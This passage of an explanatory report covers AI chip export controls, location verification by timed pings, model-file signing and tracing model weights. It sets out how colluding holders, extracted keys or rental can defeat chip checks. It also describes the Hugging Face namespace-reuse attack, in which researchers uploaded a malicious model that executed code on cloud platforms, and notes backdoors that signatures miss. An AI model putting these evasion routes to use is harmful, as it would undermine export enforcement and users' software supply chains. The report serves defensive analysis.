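Collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose the distributor and the reseller agree to record that the server passed from one to the other on 20 March, when the distributor actually sent it to a smuggler. Both sign the record with their own keys, and they can also include a valid answer from the chip, forwarded by the smuggler. Every signature and hash in the false record is then correct.

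Even then, some facts remain provable. If the maker is honest, it did hand the server to the distributor. Neither colluding company can plausibly deny making its statement without claiming that somebody stole its key. If investigators later find the server in the smuggler's warehouse, they have signed evidence against both companies. The log also prevents the pair from inventing the sale afterwards and backdating it, as Mr. Unlimited and Rapid's Tex allegedly did with their invoices and pedigrees.

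The colluders also have a problem if the reseller wants to sell the server to an honest customer, who can isolate the machine from any network and challenge the chip to check that it is really there. Two neighbouring holders can't pass off a substitute to a careful buyer, but they can hide a detour between them. They could bring the real server back after three months with the smuggler, and the customer would have no way to tell.

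If the dishonest holder claims to be the end user, as Company-1 allegedly did in the Supermicro case, no customer will make that check.

A holder can also fail to record a transfer. If the data centre gives the server to someone else without recording it, the log still lists the data centre as the holder, and all the hashes and signatures remain valid. The data centre can also hand over its private key, so that the new holder can sign records in its name. The log then proves only that the data centre accepted the server on a certain date and that nobody has recorded another transfer since.

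Whether a record of past holders matters depends on what the next holder wants to do with the item. Sellers of black-market HIV medicine needed a plausible history for every bottle, because the medicine had to go back through pharmacies before anyone could bill an insurer for it. A pharmacy that insisted on signed chains of custody would have made their business much harder. But someone who smuggles a GPU to train AI models never has to show anyone its history.

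A regulator could require the last recorded holder of a chip to prove every month that it still has the chip. If the holder failed to answer, the regulator would have a reason to send an inspector. But a holder that has sold the chip could have a cooperative buyer answer for it, so the regulator would also need a way to check where the answer came from.

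## Checking where an AI chip is

Location verification means any method of checking where an exported chip physically is. A regulator can do this by timing the chip's response, since a signal takes longer to travel to Shenzhen and back than across town. Specialists call this method ping-based or delay-based location verification.

### Timing a signed reply

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge and starts a timer, which it stops when the signed answer arrives. If *T* is the measured time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* between server and chip must satisfy

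*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2.

The round-trip time is divided by 2 because the signal has to travel both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in a data centre in China, because even the southern tip of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away.

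Radio waves in air travel faster than light in fibre, at almost 300,000 km a second, so a checker who wants a limit that no smuggler can beat should use that figure. The same 10 milliseconds then allows a distance of up to 1,500 km, which still doesn't reach Hainan.

The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server, so its fastest possible reply over fibre takes 3 milliseconds. If the owner holds the reply back for another 7 milliseconds, it shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km. To seem within 100 km, the chip would have to reply within 1 millisecond, before the challenge had even reached it. It can't sign the answer in advance, because nobody knows the random value until the server sends it.

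Replies from honest chips also take longer than the ideal, because cables take detours and routers add delay. These delays can only add time, so the server can send a hundred challenges and keep only the fastest reply. If the chip needs at least 4 milliseconds to sign its reply, that adds 400 km to the distance limit unless the server subtracts those 4 milliseconds. The subtraction is safe only if nobody can produce the same signature faster on other equipment.

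Ordinary internet geolocation instead converts delays from several servers into estimated distances and finds the location that best fits them. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) identifies this conversion as the main source of error. It also warns that standard pings don't protect the timing, so an attacker can shorten or lengthen the measured delays and forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres. Signed replies prevent the shortening, but added delay could still shift a best-fit estimate, so an export inspector should rely only on the upper limit on distance.

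### Locating the key

Timing can also help expose a warehouse filled with cheap computers that forward each challenge to the real GPUs in China. If the warehouse is in Kuala Lumpur and the GPUs are in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, forwarding over fibre adds at least 25 milliseconds to every answer. An inspector timing the answers in the warehouse could detect this delay, provided that the chip's signing time varies by less than the delay.

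But timing locates only the key. A laptop in Singapore with a key extracted from a GPU in Shenzhen would pass every check.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by small hardware differences instead of stored keys. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had already measured with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Before fingerprinting could replace keys, it would have to work equally well on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and against people trying to imitate a fingerprint. The checker would also need to link the fingerprint to the timed reply. Otherwise, a nearby computer could send the reply while the GPU sent its fingerprint from China.

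### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks, gives a figure of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, for 2024.

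Feldgoise explains that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total amount smuggled. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) used statistical models to estimate that total. The hard part is guessing what share of smuggling anyone has detected. The total is twice the known amount if investigators have found half of it, but ten times the known amount if they have found a tenth.

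Even Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said on a trip to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

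### Pings, inspections and video

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET study of which methods could help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. They assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. For geolocation, they considered satellite positioning, timed pings, and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

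Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning, for example, is insecure because the chip's owner controls the antenna and could feed it a false signal.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The result is strong, but the scenarios all come from one model, so they share any errors in its assumptions about costs and evasion. The comparison also covers only value for money, and an inspector who opens a server may find things that no ping would reveal. The researchers recommend inspections as a supplement, especially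 for following up suspicious cases.

Accuracy is one of the main limits. CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a report by Tech Times. That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip in fibre. A regulator therefore usually can't tell two neighbouring data centres apart, and might not be able to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the Malaysian border. It can much more easily tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen.

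*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares methods that could be in use within about a year and recommends using them in layers. Timed pings would come first because they are cheap and give almost immediate results. An anomaly would lead to a video check or a visit.

| Method | CSET's assessment | IAPS's assessment |
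|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria; useful for follow-up | Effective but expensive; best for high-risk exports |
| Video inspection | Not secure enough | Cheaper, but open to staging and AI-generated video |
| Timed pings | Meets all four criteria; more cost-effective than inspections | Good first check; little use before installation |

The two organisations disagree mainly about video. CSET's view better fits the Supermicro case, in which an auditor allegedly accepted photos and videos of staged servers. A live walkthrough directed by the auditor would be harder to fake than a prepared video, but it still seems unwise to let a video call settle the matter when a failed ping has already raised suspicion.

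Avellar also notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage, because a boxed GPU can't reply. This is a serious gap, since smugglers can divert servers before anyone has switched them on. The regulator could set a deadline for each chip's first reply and investigate if the chip misses it. A missed deadline wouldn't prove diversion by itself, because a construction delay could also cause one.

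### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool also checks location. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia says customers can use the results in BIS audits.

The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is about right, smugglers moved more than four times that many in two years. For now, the covered GPUs are also the wrong ones to watch, because an owner who has sold chips to China has no reason to install the software voluntarily. The new requirement partly addresses this problem by making installation mandatory for one group of buyers.

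The announcement doesn't explain how the tool determines location, but according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server telemetry and communications latency. A dishonest owner may be able to falsify the telemetry, and latency reliably limits how far the GPU can be from a server only if the server is trusted and times a reply that the GPU itself has signed. The tool can't attest Hopper chips such as the H100, so its evidence of their location is probably weaker.

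Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia also didn't say when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement is hard to evaluate without a start date or penalty. Nvidia didn't say whether BIS will receive any of the data outside an audit, either.

Some customers may accept the tool willingly if it helps them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would promise to use it if that helped get sales approved. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, a written statement to the Senate, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect smuggling but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

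### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make such checks compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 and offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

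Timed pings through a trusted landmark server would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits or regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It would have to report to Congress on its plans within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. If the bill became law in late December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July and September 2027.

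The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, and Commerce may waive them if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness. They apply to exports and transfers, so a chip already abroad would apparently be covered only if somebody exported or transferred it again.

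Accounts of the bill's first vote conflict. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) confirms that the committee approved it on 26 March 2026 but gives no count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual votes. *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Huizenga's office, gives the result as 42–0. The official action line, as copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, also gives 42–0, "by the Yeas and Nays", so a recorded vote is more likely.

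By July the Chip Security Act was due to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill too, according to an article that Senator Banks's office republished as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 8 December 2026 negotiators released a joint text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The House Rules Committee was to take up the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Chip Security Act was therefore close to becoming law but had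 not yet passed, and negotiators may have changed details since June.

### Cost, security and usefulness

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

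Checking location also seems to require only modest work and infrastructure. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* expects that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, with little work involved. The article also cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

That leaves out the cost of following up alerts. If daily checks on 100,000 GPUs had the same 0.08% alert rate as the European medicines system, BIS or the exporters would have to explain 80 alerts a day, many of them from machines that were switched off. Avellar describes BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and thinks even the $450 million requested for 2027 wouldn't fully close the gap.

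The industry association has also argued that hurried legislation on "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Some opponents compare the plan to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s designed to let officials decrypt users' calls. The Center for AI Safety rejects the comparison, arguing that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that chip operators already record each GPU's temperature and power use.

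The Clipper comparison is weak, because a timed reply reveals a chip's rough location but none of the data on it. But the June text does not support the assurance that data stays with companies. Commerce may keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and may require companies to supply the information. The critics also have a point about new vulnerabilities, since an attacker can probe any firmware that answers outside messages. The text calls for Commerce to study that risk in its later reviews.

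Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. This seems a serious flaw, given the allegations about staged servers in the Supermicro case. Rehman also notes that the original bill set the main deadline at 180 days. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, would have required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The June text only allows Commerce to impose that requirement.

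Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a more fundamental objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore, for example, could be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters reply that a check can be worthwhile even if it doesn't catch everyone. Feldgoise expects location verification to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter. This is a reasonable case for a cheap check, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of compliance with export rules.

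### Where a chip has been and who uses it

A timed reply shows roughly where the key was at one moment. If a chip replies from Singapore on 1 December and again on 31 December, it could have spent the weeks between in Shenzhen. More frequent checks make this harder. A flight between the two cities takes about four hours, so a chip that has to reply every hour can't be moved there unnoticed, and one that has to reply every day would have little time to do useful work there. A long series of replies can serve as a location history, but only from the day the checks begin, and if the chip is offline for a month, supposedly for repairs, the history doesn't cover that month.

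Even a complete location history doesn't show who has had custody of a chip. The owner of a data centre can sell the GPUs, or the whole company, without moving any servers, and the chips will reply to location checks just as fast as before. For this reason, CNAS (2025) recommended both software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China and a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands. A dishonest seller could ignore that duty, just as they could leave a sale out of any custody record.

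Renting is even harder to detect, because neither the chip's location nor its owner changes. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A GPU rented this way would pass every location check without anyone falsifying its location.

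In November 2026 the Commerce Department responded with a rule on sales to third-party data centres abroad, described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. This gives officials a chance to ask who the customers will be before the chips leave. Avellar suggests that exporters also search company filings for hidden owners and compare a buyer's stated purpose with its actual business. But the ownership search happens before export, so it can't show who is using a GPU a year later. For that, an investigator would need the cloud company's customer records, and would have to trust that the company had kept them honestly.

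## Hashes and signatures for model files

Developers' programs often download AI models by name from websites called model hubs. Hugging Face, a popular hub, hosts more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Each model name on Hugging Face consists of the author's account name, a slash and the name of the model. Only one account can have a given name at any time, but the name can pass to somebody else.

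### How a model name changes hands

After a user deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, explain the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. After DentalAI deletes its account, an attacker registers the name and uploads a malicious model also called toothfAIry. Programs that still request DentalAI/toothfAIry then download the malicious model.

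In this case, the name stops working for a while, so someone may notice. Users get no such warning if DentalAI first transfers the model to another company, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new address. If DentalAI then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and programs start downloading the attacker's model without interruption.

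Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that would connect to their server. When the platform deployed the model, the code ran and gave them access to the environment hosting it. Vertex AI listed such models as verified, but this meant only that Google had checked they could run there.

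The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could register. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared. This helps Vertex AI's customers but not the open-source projects, and Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

Even without a takeover, an owner can change the files behind a name. Unless a developer asks for a particular version, Hugging Face's software normally fetches the latest one. A version label such as "v1.2" helps only if the owner never moves it to different files.

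Saraf and Balassiano recommend asking for a specific commit, which is a saved state of the model's files. Its identifier is a hash that depends on the files' contents. An attacker who takes over DentalAI's name can't give different files the old identifier, so a program that asks for the old commit gets either the original files or an error. The program still relies on Hugging Face to send the right files, unless it recomputes the hashes itself.

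A hash identifies only one version of a file, so when the maker fixes a fault, the developer needs a new hash and a reason to trust it. With a digital signature, the developer can decide once to trust the maker and then accept any version the maker has signed.

### Signing a list of hashes

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for such signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025).

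A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbered pieces and back. The signing software computes a hash of every file, using SHA-256 unless the signer chooses another method. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, which it then signs. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signature goes into a separate file, so nobody has to modify or repackage the model.

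To verify the model, the user's software first checks the signature on the manifest. It then recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with those in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates that a signed IBM model no longer passes verification after its configuration file is deleted.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but an attacker could then combine the signed weights from one version with the signed configuration from another. Every signature would be valid even though the maker never released that combination. A signed manifest prevents this because it covers all the files in a release.

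The manifest also makes large models easier to verify. Nvidia's catalogue lists a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 that is about 131 GB. Hashing it in one pass at 1 GB a second would take over two minutes, but a computer can hash several files, or parts of one large file, at the same time. A hub may also offer the same weights in several formats, and a user who needs only one can check just that format's files.

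### One changed bit, a new tokenizer and a smaller copy

Suppose a maker signs a model made up of three files, and three people each publish an altered copy with the original signature. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| File | Signed manifest | One bit changed | Tokenizer replaced | Quantised copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | d408 (fails) | 7c1e (matches) | 21f9 (fails) |
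| Configuration | 90ab | 90ab (matches) | 90ab (matches) | e35d (fails) |
| Tokenizer | 3f52 | 3f52 (matches) | b617 (fails) | 3f52 (matches) |

All three copies fail verification because each has at least one file that doesn't match its hash in the manifest. The signature on the manifest is still valid, since nobody has changed it.

The first copy differs from the original in one bit of one weight, but the new hash doesn't show how much that change matters. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. If the weight is 0.5, changing its last bit makes it about 0.504, which would hardly matter, but changing a different bit makes it about 1.7 × 10^38, which would probably ruin the model's output.

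All the weights in the second copy are genuine, but if the new tokenizer swaps the numbers for "yes" and "no", the program will print "no" when the model outputs the original number for "yes". A user who checked only the weights would miss the swap.

Someone has quantised the third copy, storing its weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits. If the allowed values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15 and one of −0.212 becomes −0.20. The quantised model usually gives similar answers, but almost all the data in the weights file is different. The configuration file changes too if it records the new format.

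The quantised copy fails the hash check even if it is harmless, because a hash depends on the file's exact bits, not on what the model does. The check also cannot distinguish an honest conversion from one in which somebody also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Recognising that altered weights came from a particular model requires comparing the weights or the models' behaviour.

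*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, advises anyone who quantises or retrains a model to sign the result. The user then has to decide whether to trust that person as well as the original maker. If the conversion always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with the original can repeat it and compare the hashes. Otherwise the user has to rely on that person's claim that the new version came from the signed original.

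An attacker could instead write a new manifest for the altered files. The maker's signature wouldn't match the new manifest, so the attacker would have to sign it with a different key. The user can detect this only by checking who signed the manifest. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* explains that there are no sensible defaults for verification, so the user must give the signing software the expected key, certificate or account.

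As with a hash, users should get that information from somewhere other than the model's own page, because the attacker who took over DentalAI's name could rewrite that page.

### Keys, certificates and short-lived certificates

OMS lets signers choose how to prove their identity.

| Method | What the user must know | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| The signer's own key | The signer's public key | Sign with the stolen key until users stop accepting it |
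| An organisation's certificate | The top-level certificate to trust | Sign with the stolen key until users learn that it is no longer valid |
| Sigstore | The signer's account name and login provider | Sign through the stolen account, but with a public record of each signature |

A plain key is the simplest method, but the signer has to give the right public key to every user and replace it everywhere if somebody steals the matching private key. An organisation's certificate scales better because the organisation can issue new signing keys under the same top-level certificate, so users don't need to obtain each one separately. With both methods, the signer must guard a private key for years, and a thief can use a stolen one without leaving any public trace.

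Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log. A user can verify the model years later, because the log entry is evidence that the signer used the certificate before it expired.

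An automated system can also sign models, so a company can sign them as soon as its training software saves them. The certificate then identifies a particular program on a service such as GitHub.

Someone who has broken into an account can still use Sigstore to sign a malicious model, but the signature will appear in the log under that account's name. This helps only if somebody checks the log, so Red Hat advises signers to monitor it for entries they didn't make.

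Google recommends Sigstore as the default for models but goes too far in arguing that the log guarantees every user exactly the same model. A dishonest maker could sign two models under one name and give each to a different customer. Both signatures would be in the log and both customers' checks would pass. The customers would discover the difference only if they compared hashes or somebody noticed the two entries.

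Model hubs can also handle the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, so authors don't have to do anything new. But if a hub that lets people reuse deleted names adopted this design, the attacker in the DentalAI example might be able to get a valid signature as DentalAI. To prevent that, the certificate would need to include an account number that the hub never reassigns.

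### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the signer signed exactly these files. If the user knows that the signer is the real maker, the signature is very strong evidence of integrity and good evidence of origin.

However, the signer may not have trained the model. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* includes a picture of the Llama 3.1 page in NGC, the company's model catalogue, with a "signed" badge. Meta trained Llama, but users verify the models in NGC with Nvidia's certificate. The signature therefore shows that Nvidia published the files. To establish that the files are Llama, users have to trust Nvidia or compare the hashes with Meta's.

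The signature also doesn't verify the training data or rule out a backdoor in the model. If someone poisons the data before training, the maker may sign the resulting model in good faith. Similarly, in an attack discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds before the company signed them, so customers received the code with a valid signature. Google acknowledges that its case for signing models assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

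Signing early reduces this risk a little. CoSAI points out that a dishonest employee could alter a model between the end of training and publication. If the training system signs the model immediately, a later change will be detectable. But an early signature can't reveal a backdoor that the model acquired during training.

### Stolen weights

If an employee copies and sells a company's unreleased model and its signature file, the signature is still valid because the files are identical to the company's. The signature even helps the thief, because the buyer can use it to check that the stolen model is genuine.

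A thief who wants to hide the model's origin can delete the signature file and sign the model under another name. This doesn't change the weights, because OMS keeps signatures separate from the models. The new signature will be valid, since the thief did sign those files.

CoSAI lists the protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, arguing that if a producer signs all its models, nobody else can release a model and pass it off as that producer's. This is true if users check signatures. But a thief usually wants to pass off the producer's model as their own, and signatures don't prevent that.

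CoSAI also says signing lets producers detect unauthorised distribution. This works for exact copies. If the company finds its model on a hub, it can show that the hashes match its manifest, even if the thief has removed the signature. An entry in Sigstore's log would also show that the company had signed those hashes before the thief did. But the thief can prevent a match by changing one bit of the weights file, and quantising the model would do so as a side effect.

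An earlier signature doesn't prove authorship, because anyone can download an unsigned model and be the first to sign it. A signature also doesn't prove that the person holding the files has a right to them, since it is equally valid on a licensed customer's copy and a thief's identical copy.

### Claims about how a model was made

A signer can also sign statements about a model. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds:

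- integrity claims, which give the hash of the model;
- provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced it;
- property claims, such as its score on a test.

In each case the signature proves who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI says users should decide whose claims to accept and reduce their trust in anyone who turns out to have made a false one.

How easily a user can check a claim about a model depends on the kind of claim. Anyone with the files can check a hash in minutes. If a maker claims that a model scored 82% on a public exam, a user can run the exam again, although the model may have seen the questions in training. If the maker claims to have trained it only on licensed medical journals, a user with the finished model has no simple way to check. A hash of the dataset would let an auditor confirm later that the maker had handed over the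 same dataset, but showing that the maker trained the model on it, and on nothing else, takes evidence about the training itself.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt model signing. At the first level, the maker signs the model's files. At the second, signatures also link the model to the models and other components it came from. A hospital could follow these links from its own fine-tuned model to a quantised copy and then to the original. At the third, makers also sign structured information about how they developed the model, and software uses it to enforce rules automatically. The hospital's system could refuse to load any model without a signed statement about its training data.

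The third level gives users much more information than the first, but also more that they can't check. A maker who lies about the training data will pass the hospital's automatic check, because the statement is present and the signature is valid.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. It generally covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. For example, if a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, a company can search its lists to find every model that used the dataset.

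The list doesn't have to be signed. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two main formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. A signature would at least identify who was responsible for the list.

Many model makers don't publish enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate a list for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, based on the model's public page. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69.

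| Information in the list | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Even the average score of 54 overstates how much the lists document about the models. The tool gives 20 points for four required fields, which contain the name and version of the list's format and the list's serial number and version. Every list got all 20 points, though these fields contain no information about the model. Nearly every list also had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder.

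The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use on any of the nearly 98,000 model pages, and it's hard to believe that none of them had one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected which fields appeared. The figure for datasets is more informative, but it counts only whether a list names any data, so the 39% would include a maker who named one dataset and left out five others.

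### Who signs models

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to offer model signing. In October 2025, IBM released its Granite 4.0 models with signatures on every published version of the weights, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*.

The two companies differ in how users get the information needed to check a signature. Nvidia tells users to download the certificate from NGC's own servers, so a careful user would compare it with a copy from another source. IBM distributes Granite through Hugging Face but publishes the expected signer on its own website, so an attacker would have to tamper with both sites. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives a certificate fingerprint and has separate instructions, based on Sigstore, for Granite 4.2 and earlier.

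Signing was rare on Hugging Face before OMS. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not make its users' public keys available, so outsiders could not easily check signatures themselves and had to rely on the "verified" label on its website.

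Nobody appears to have published a count of how many Hugging Face models now have OMS signatures. The 2023 figure covers a different kind of signature and is too old to be a good guide. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, and might extend model signing from its own catalogue to the much larger hub.

The software may still be putting some organisations off. Google called version 1.0 the first stable release, but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for an update that October, still labels the software "alpha", meaning an early test version. Users also have to check signatures themselves unless their hub or company does it for them. IBM's instructions for Granite involve downloading the large files, installing the signing tool and typing a command with the right account name, but the model will load even if the user skips the check.

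## Tracing altered model weights to their source

Suppose a company finds a model on a hub that behaves much like its own. The hashes don't match, but any change to the weights would cause that. Someone may have fine-tuned the company's model (trained it further on new data), pruned it by setting some weights to zero or removing whole layers, or merged its weights with another model's. A thief can also reorder and rescale the weights, which changes most of the numbers in the file but not the model's answers.

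The company wants to know the suspect model's lineage, meaning whether its weights derive from the company's. It could measure a model fingerprint, a property the model has without anyone adding a signal to identify it. This can work even for models that are already public. Or it could look for a model watermark, a signal it deliberately put into its own model before release. Some papers use "fingerprint" for both.

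### Comparing the weights

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two models using only the numbers in their files. Their method relies on the standard design of language models, which is a stack of blocks. Each block receives a list of *d* numbers, calculates a correction and adds it to the list. In the part of the block that the method uses, a matrix *P* expands the *d* numbers into a longer list of intermediate values, and a matrix *Q* condenses these into a correction of *d* numbers. The comparison has five steps:

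1. Multiply the two matrices in each block. The product *M* = *QP* is a square grid of *d* × *d* numbers.
2. Subtract the average of the diagonal from every number on the diagonal. In symbols, *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*, where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal and *I* is a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Write *R* out as one long list and scale it to length 1. This is the block's signature.
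4. Compare every signature in one model with every signature in the other, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Then pair up the blocks in the way that gives the highest total. Blocks with a weak diagonal count for less in the pairing, because their signatures are less reliable.
5. Average the similarity over all *L* pairs of blocks:

score = (1/*L*) Σ *s*ᵢ · *t*ᵢ,

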